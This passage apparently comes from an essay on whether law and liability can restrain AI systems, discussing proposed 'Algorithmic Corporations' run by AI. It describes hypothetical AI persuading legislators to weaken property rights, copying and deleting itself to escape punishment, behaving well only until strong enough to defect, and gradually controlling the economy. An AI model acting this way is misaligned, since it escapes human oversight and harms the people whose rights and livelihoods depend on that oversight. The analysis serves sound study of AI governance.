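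Even if the machines obeyed human law, they could turn it to their advantage. Bengio notes that society built its defences against human wrongdoers, and that these defences may not hold against a stronger intelligence. Powerful companies already find more loopholes than weaker ones and lobby to change the laws. He accepts that many weak people can restrain a few strong ones by acting together, as in a democracy. But an AI better than people at law and persuasion might talk legislators into weakening property rights, and Hanson's retirees could then legally lose everything.

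### AI-run companies with something to lose

Courts have little power over an AI that owns nothing, because it can't pay damages. Shavell calls such a party "judgment proof". Arbel and colleagues propose "Algorithmic Corporations", companies that people own and AI systems run. Such a company would hold the money and computing power that its AI managers needed for their goals, and a court could take some of these away if the company harmed someone. Like the offenders in Becker's model, managers that cared nothing about the law would still take precautions whenever the expected penalty exceeded the cost of the precautions.

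The proposal also addresses the problem of working out whom to punish, which ordinary companies don't create. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. Punishing her won't deter her sister if the sister doesn't care about her. A court could face the same problem with an AI that can copy itself and delete the copies. Under their scheme, every contract or payment would need a digital certificate identifying the company. AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because any other system might waste the company's money or break the law in its name.

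Companies respond to liability, as the rise in pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling showed, and an AI that calculated carefully might respond more consistently. But it would also notice every case where the penalty was too small or too late to matter, as it was at DuPont. Some of DuPont's staff objected anyway, whereas an AI-run company might have no staff to object. Arbel and colleagues also concede that the company's human owners might pay themselves its assets rather than let the AI spend them on its own goals. An AI that expected this would have less to lose, which would weaken the incentive further.

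Critics also worry that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Arbel and colleagues reply that a lawful way to acquire resources makes rebellion less tempting, and that other AI-run companies would defend an order they profited from. Both replies are convincing while each company is small compared with all the others. They don't apply to a company more powerful than the rest combined, and the second reply is doubtful if the others run on copies of the same model. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to vary their training methods, so that AI systems don't all have the same goals.

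AI-run companies could gradually come to control much of the economy without any rebellion, the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues fear. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax these companies and share out the money, perhaps as a basic income for everyone. That would give the person who needs 5 and earns 2 the other 3. But she would keep receiving it only while her government answered to people like her, and the companies paying the tax would have the money and a reason to lobby against it.
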